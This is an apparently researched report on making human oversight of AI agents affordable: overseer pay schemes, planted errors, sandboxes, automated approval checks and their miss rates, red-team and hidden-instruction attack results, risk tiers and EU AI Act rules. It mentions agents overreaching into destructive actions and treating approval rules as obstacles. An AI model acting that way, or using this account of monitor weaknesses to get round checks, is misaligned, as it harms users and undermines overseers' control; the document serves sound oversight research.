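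AI can also raise what employers must pay for careful work without making errors rarer. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a case where AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds and takes 60 units of effort, while adequate work succeeds 80% of the time and takes 40. To get careful work, the employer must pay at least 100 for success, because the extra 20 units of effort raise the chance of success by only 20 percentage points. If AI cuts the effort to 45 and 10, the gap grows to 35 units and the minimum payment rises to 175. Employers may then stop paying for careful work, which can leave both employers and workers worse off.

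### Can a better pay rule help?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends well beyond a simple bonus. In their model, the AI has error rate *p* and the worker's choice of effort sets the catch rate *s*, so the final work is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). The employer sees only whether the final work is correct.

The first theorem applies when workers care only about their average pay and their pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers. Keeping effort above a given level costs at least *C*/*p* per task, where *p* is the error rate and *C* depends on the level of effort. Each tenfold fall in the error rate raises this minimum tenfold.

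The second theorem covers any rule based on accuracy, including random spot checks, special rewards for very high accuracy and comparisons with other workers' answers. For the same kind of worker, pay must be at least *C* log(1/*p*). This minimum rises much more slowly, by the same amount each time the error rate *p* falls tenfold, but it has no upper limit.

Both proofs start from the fact that extra effort improves accuracy only when the AI has made an error, so its effect is proportional to *p*. To compensate, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least *C*/*p*. If pay rises at the same rate at every level of accuracy, total pay must also be about *C*/*p*. An employer can save money with a rule that is steep only near perfect accuracy, but the rule still needs a slope of at least *C*/(1 − *x*) at each accuracy *x*. Adding up these slopes from zero to 1 − *p* gives a total of at least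 *C* log(1/*p*).

The second proof assumes that one pay rule must work at every violation rate. An employer who knows the rate can do much better by paying for whole batches. At a 1% rate, an overseer who checks all 100 jobs in a batch has a 92% chance of leaving no violations in it, compared with 37% for one who checks none. A bonus of 90 hours' pay for a clean batch, or 54 minutes per job, is enough to keep the overseer checking.

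If the employer pays the bonus by the batch, the batch has to grow as violations become rarer, to about 1,000 jobs at a 0.1% rate. The overseer then waits longer for the bonus and can lose it all through one unlucky miss. As with any accuracy bonus, the employer also has to find out about the violations the overseer missed.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers a bonus for catching errors that the employer plants in the work. If a share *ρ* of tasks contains a planted error and each catch earns a bonus *b*, the worker's reward for effort depends on *ρ* × *b*, not on the agent's own error rate. The worker can't tell which tasks contain planted errors without checking, so the same effort also finds real ones. In the simplest case, the catch rate on real errors equals *ρ* × *b*, in suitable units.

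The table compares four bonuses, each just large enough to make the overseer in the worked example do the 30-minute check. All amounts are in working time.

| What earns the bonus | Bonus at *q* = 10% | Bonus at *q* = 1% | Average pay per job at *q* = 10% | Average pay per job at *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each clean job | 5.4 hours | 54 hours | 5.4 hours | 54 hours |
| Each clean batch (10 jobs at 10%, 100 at 1%) | 8.7 hours | 90 hours | 48 minutes | 50 minutes |
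| Each real violation caught | 5.4 hours | 54 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Each planted violation caught, with one in 5% of jobs | 11 hours | 11 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Most of the saving comes from paying the overseer for catching violations instead of for clean work, because an overseer who doesn't check then earns nothing. Rewarding the overseer for catching real violations costs the same on average as rewarding them for catching planted ones. The theorems don't rule out a reward for real catches, since they cover only pay based on whether the final work is correct. But at a 1% violation rate, the overseer would earn that reward only about once in 109 jobs, and could earn more by giving the agent careless instructions that lead to violations. With planted violations, the overseer earns a bonus about once in 22 jobs, and the employer knows in advance what there is to find.

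The average pay for planted violations doesn't include the cost of preparing them. The planted violations also have to resemble the agent's real ones, or overseers will learn to recognize them and check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real errors that people have already corrected, or altering the AI's output in plausible ways. They argue that the bonus can still work if workers suspect which items are planted, as long as they can't be certain.

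Yin and colleagues also simulated data labelling for a survey and a study of proteins, combining planted errors with a method for choosing which items to send to people. Their approach cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the model assumes, so the results don't show how real people would behave.

### When workers overrate the AI

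Workers in these pay models know how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) studies what happens when workers overestimate its reliability. In the paper's model, a worker sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result using the same search formula as in the worked example. The worker divides a fixed amount of time to complete as many successful projects as possible.

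The next table applies their equations to an 8-hour day, with 12 minutes to set up each project and a mean of 12 minutes to find and correct an error.

| AI | Review per project | Projects attempted | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 minutes | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Right 29% of the time, and the worker knows it | 7.4 minutes | 24.8 | 15.3 |
| Right 29% of the time, but the worker believes 50% | 0 minutes | 40 | 11.7 |
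| Right 50% of the time, and the worker knows it | 0 minutes | 40 | 20 |

(Without AI, the review time is the time the worker spends doing the project.)

Workers who judge the AI correctly always get at least as much done when it improves. Workers who overrate it cut their reviews too far, and if they overrate it enough, they complete fewer successful projects than they would without AI. Their output recovers as the AI improves further, because they have no more review time to cut.

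In this model a failed project wastes the worker's time but does no other harm, so a worker can sensibly skip reviews of an AI that is wrong half the time. If an escaped violation causes a loss of 21 hours, overrating the agent does more damage, and overseers who miss violations are likely to overrate it. Qi and Wang also show that a firm that pays for each use of the AI can profit from mildly sceptical workers, who review more carefully than they would if they judged the AI correctly.

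### An experiment with three pay schemes

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether pay changes how much people rely on AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. Participants in all three groups could earn up to £1.80 from their answers.

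| Pay for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it themselves | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. But people in the bonus groups often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer. Some had probably examined the image and agreed with the AI, while others said they did this to collect the bonus.

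The evidence that either bonus changed accuracy is weak. Holstein and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but the effect sizes are only about 0.1. With 60 people in each group, an effect would normally need to be about 0.36 to be statistically significant. The largest gain from the targeted bonus was on images where people usually do better than the AI. Accuracy there rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, but even that effect size is only 0.25. People with the targeted bonus also finished fewer images, so they gave slightly fewer correct answers in total.

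The experiment shows that people respond quickly to small payments, including by doing whatever earns the bonus without the effort it was meant to encourage. It doesn't test the contracting paradox, because the AI was often wrong and the bonuses rewarded working alone rather than catching rare errors.

### Duty, liability and reputation

Many people check work carefully without a bonus, because they take pride in it or fear the consequences of a mistake. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Whether that is true depends on what those norms require people to do.

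The same calculation applies whether a person checks for a bonus or only to prevent harm. At a 1% violation rate, the overseer in the worked example would find the 30-minute check worthwhile only if letting a violation escape seemed at least as bad as 54 hours of extra work. Liability and reputation also give people less reason to check as errors become rarer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional who can check an AI's advice before taking a risky action. Both liability and reputation can keep the professional checking, but even one who is liable for all the harm stops checking once the AI is accurate enough.

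Suppose, for illustration, that an action gains a professional 1 but turns out badly half the time, causing 10 in harm to others and 4 in damage to the professional's reputation. A check costs 0.1 and exposes 80% of unreliable advice. De Chiara and colleagues' formula then implies that a professional who is liable for the harm stops checking once the advice is reliable more than 98% of the time. If the AI's developer is liable instead, the professional risks only their reputation and stops checking above 87.5%.

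It can be right to stop checking. In this model, a fully liable professional stops exactly when further checks would cost society more than they save, much as the ideal overseer does at the no-check threshold. The paradox causes harm when an employee stops while checks are still worthwhile for everyone else. Liability can prevent this only if someone traces the violation to the overseer, and the overseer bears the loss and can afford it. Liability didn't deter the New York lawyer, mentioned by De Chiara and colleagues, who filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented.

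A duty to do the check itself can remain stronger as the agent improves, because it doesn't depend on how often the agent breaks a rule. An employer can reinforce it by paying overseers for time spent checking and by recording which files they open. But someone can open a file without taking in its contents, as some volunteers did in the life-support simulations. Even radiologists miss many cancers when cancer is rare.

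## What can make oversight of a partly compliant agent affordable?

Oversight takes less human time when software prevents or blocks most violations and people focus on work where a mistake would do the most harm. Developers of coding agents have measured how well such software works. There is less evidence on how to make work easier to check. Planting known errors in the work helps people find rare errors, but mainly ones of the same kind as those planted.

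### Fixed technical limits

A technical limit lowers the violation rate by making some violations impossible. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access and can write only to the folder it is working in. Without network access, it can't send customer records to a website, however it interprets its instructions. Removing the tools that allowed a shortcut had a similar effect in Shin's file-reading experiment.

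If such limits rule out half the violations of an agent that breaks a rule in 18% of jobs, the total time for a delegated job in the worked example, with ideal checking, falls from 63.5 minutes to about 50. That is less than the 60 minutes it takes to do the job by hand.

Limits work only for rules that a computer can apply without judgement. No sandbox would have stopped the agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Limits also get in the way of legitimate work, and people respond by removing them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

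Most work fits inside the limits, however. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed approval, and each would have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand.

### Automated approval checks

An automated check can answer most of these requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. A language model checks nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

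The check starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which assesses whether the user authorized them. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the check directly. When Anthropic included this material, the check did worse on real cases. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the check missed the fewest actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

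| Test of the check | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms about twentyfold but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history.

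A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry and takes none of the user's time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a human for approval, or ends the session if nobody is available.

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious unrequested harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

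These figures are limited evidence because users chose their own mode and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its systems flagged. If the systems had flagged 3% of auto mode sessions and 1% of manual ones, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 sessions per 10,000 compared with 6.3 in manual mode. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoids this problem because the check and the testers judged the same commands.

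The share of sessions with a block is not good evidence either. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as a sign that the check is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions would have a 10% chance of a block even if the agent did nothing wrong.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only requests to leave the sandbox. A separate agent weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely consequences. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, this agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven, so only three requests reached the user.

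| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the check examines | Most actions that could do harm outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of artificial ones |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user or ends the session | Stops the run |

The miss rates aren't comparable, because one comes from real actions and the other from artificial ones. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested both products with the same 72 hidden-instruction attacks, trying each attack ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without approvals and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with approvals switched off, so the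 test shows little about what Anthropic's check adds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

An automated check may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on similar models. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the actions of Claude agents. Trębacz and colleagues reply that an agent under pressure to finish may treat an approval rule as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. The 17% miss rate also reflects some shared blind spots, since all 52 actions were real attempts by Claude agents. But these were all actions that an employee had refused or that came to light afterwards, so the figure can't include violations that everyone overlooked.

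Outside attackers can expose some of the remaining weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks devising attacks on auto mode. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

Suppose a check stopped 83% of all violations by an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its actions. The share of 20-action jobs with a violation would fall from 18% to 3.3%, and the total time per job would fall from 63.5 minutes to 34.5. If the remaining violations took a person twice as long to find, the total would be about 44 minutes. Existing checks would save less time, because they look for destructive or unauthorized actions and would probably miss an agent that misquotes a cancellation policy.

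Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked Auto-review into approving commands and that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### Putting human review where it matters

People can save time by checking some actions more thoroughly than others. Guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, titled *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, and medium-risk actions run with a notice to the operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

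Some users already work this way. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks each action by hand when an agent is changing live systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, goes back to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' code.

Tiers reduce the average time lost to an escaped violation by concentrating checks on the jobs where that loss is high. Suppose the agent in the worked example breaks a rule in 2% of jobs, and a tenth of its jobs are high-stakes. An escaped violation wastes 171 hours in a high-stakes job and 4 hours 20 minutes in any other, so the average is still 21 hours.

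| | Checking per job | Jobs with an escaped violation | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same check for every job | 8.3 minutes | 1% | 27.5 minutes |
| With tiers: high-stakes jobs | 34 minutes | 0.1% | 53.2 minutes |
| With tiers: all other jobs | 0 minutes | 2% | 11.2 minutes |
| With tiers: average | 3.4 minutes | 1.8% | 15.4 minutes |

Tiers let more violations through overall but cut the total time by almost half. Someone has to recognize the high-stakes jobs in advance to get this saving, but the sorting can be imperfect. If one in ten high-stakes jobs went unchecked by mistake, the average time would rise only to about 17 minutes.

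A firm can audit a random sample of the unchecked jobs to see whether it is sorting jobs by risk correctly. Sampling would miss most rare disasters, but that matters less if the jobs that could cause one already go to a reviewer. However, if only 1% of the supposedly low-risk jobs are actually high-risk, the auditor may have to check hundreds to find one.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a formula for spreading a limited review budget across different kinds of task. Let *σ* be the share of the agent's results that are right before anyone corrects them, and *α* the amount of that kind of work to delegate under review. The model minimizes the sum of

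*α*² / √(*σ*(1 − *σ*))

over all kinds of task, while still delivering a required amount of correct work. Squaring *α* makes each further unit of oversight on one kind of task cost more than the last, which spreads the work out. The solution makes *α* proportional to

*σ* × √(*σ*(1 − *σ*)),

which is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Azevedo's explanation is that reviewers rarely find an error when the agent is nearly always right, and have to redo too much when it is usually wrong. Taken literally, however, the formula also gives the agent less of the work it does best. A firm would normally want to delegate that work and check it lightly, so the formula makes more sense as a guide to where to put reviewers.

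The model also gives the smallest share of results that people must review to reach a quality target:

(target − *σ*) / ((1 − *σ*) × catch rate)

Suppose an agent complies in 82% of jobs and the employer wants 95% of finished jobs to be free of violations. If reviewers catch 86% of the violations in the jobs they check, they must review 84% of the jobs. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing every job would raise the share of clean jobs only to about 84%, so the employer would need a better agent or better reviewers.

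Azevedo also warns that good corrections can hide a poor agent. If reviewers catch 86% of this agent's violations, 97.5% of finished jobs are clean. A manager who sees only finished jobs might stop the reviews, and the violation rate in finished jobs would return to 18%. Azevedo therefore recommends recording results before and after correction. In a simulation, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

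Azevedo tested the model mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions. The model counts every error equally and assumes a fixed catch rate, so it does not account for rare disasters or for reviewers whose attention fades. Azevedo also did not compare it with established ways of allocating reviews.

### Work that is easier to check

When work is easier to check, a reviewer finds violations faster, which lowers the break-even compliance rate. A list of changed lines saves the reviewer from reading a whole program, and a link beside each figure in a brief saves them from searching for the source.

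Showing a reviewer less can also hide violations. OpenAI says most earlier attempts at automated code review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is the fastest method, but the reviewer often misses how a change affects the rest of the program. When OpenAI let a GPT-5 reviewer open the whole project and run its code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Human reviewers may face the same trade-off, but the test covered only AI reviewers.

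A plan lets a person object before the agent acts, when a correction takes little work, but it can't show whether the agent then followed it. Tests and numerical scores can replace hours of watching. Vorwerck describes a Nuro agent that worked on improving a measurable result from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. But a score can improve while the agent breaks a rule that the score doesn't measure.

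The agent's account can also mislead a reviewer. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its likely impact and a history of earlier steps. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they can't affect the result. Nobody has shown whether human reviewers do better with or without these explanations. Reviewers can more safely rely on evidence that the agent didn't write, such as an automatically generated list of changes or a test that another person wrote from the requirements.

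### Planted violations

Planted violations are meant to raise the catch rate by making violations seem more common. Airports have long used a similar method, threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. According to its *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration uses the method to test officers and keep them attentive.

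The clearest evidence that planting targets helps comes from laboratory experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar shapes, and mixed 50 planted targets into 150 or 250 ordinary searches. The students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In two of the four experiments, the share they found rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%.

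The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for two letters but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter, but didn't examine more of the display. An overseer whose employer plants only missing signatures might therefore get better at noticing those but not an unauthorized dismissal.

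Evidence from airports is less direct. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted threat projection, compared with airports that had not. Those airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data on the system are secret. Airports also plant threats far less often than the experiments did, where planted targets appeared in a sixth to a quarter of all searches.

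In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item in a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted threats. Scores on planted threats therefore help to identify weaker screeners but overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. All the screeners worked with planted threats, so the study can't show whether these made them more attentive.

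Some planted threats are easy to recognize as fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%), which suggests that careful placement can avoid most of them. Despite some unrealistic images, scores in Buser's study predicted performance on real items.

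Screeners may also relax once they learn from the system that an image contained no planted threat, even though it could still contain a real one. Buser and colleagues therefore advise against replacing covert tests with threat image projection.

Testing overseers with planted violations also takes time. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 planted threats for a rough comparison between people, and more if the results had consequences for the screener. An overseer who checks 13 jobs a day, with a planted violation in 5% of them, would take more than 150 working days to see 100 planted violations.

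Planting violations may take more time than it saves when real violations are rare. If planting raised the catch rate by 7 percentage points, it would save about 1.7 minutes per job at a violation rate of 2%. Suppose each planted violation takes 30 minutes to prepare, and the overseer then has to check the job again without it. Planting one in 5% of jobs would take an average of about 1.9 minutes per job. Reusing planted violations would save preparation time but make them easier to recognize. An employer might still plant violations to learn the overseer's catch rate or to pay the bonuses that Yin and colleagues propose.

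### What the law requires

Some employers will have to provide human oversight whether or not it saves time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to stop the system or override its decisions, according to the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

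These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated to October 2026, explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Many coding and office agents will probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

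Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so it appears to allow technical limits, automated checks and risk tiers. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second person may not help much if both expect the system to be right. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people searching in pairs miss fewer rare targets.

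Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when an overseer understands a system well enough or recognizes automation bias, and that compliance tests will be complex to develop. A firm could plant violations to measure its overseers' catch rate, but Article 14 does not set a minimum rate.
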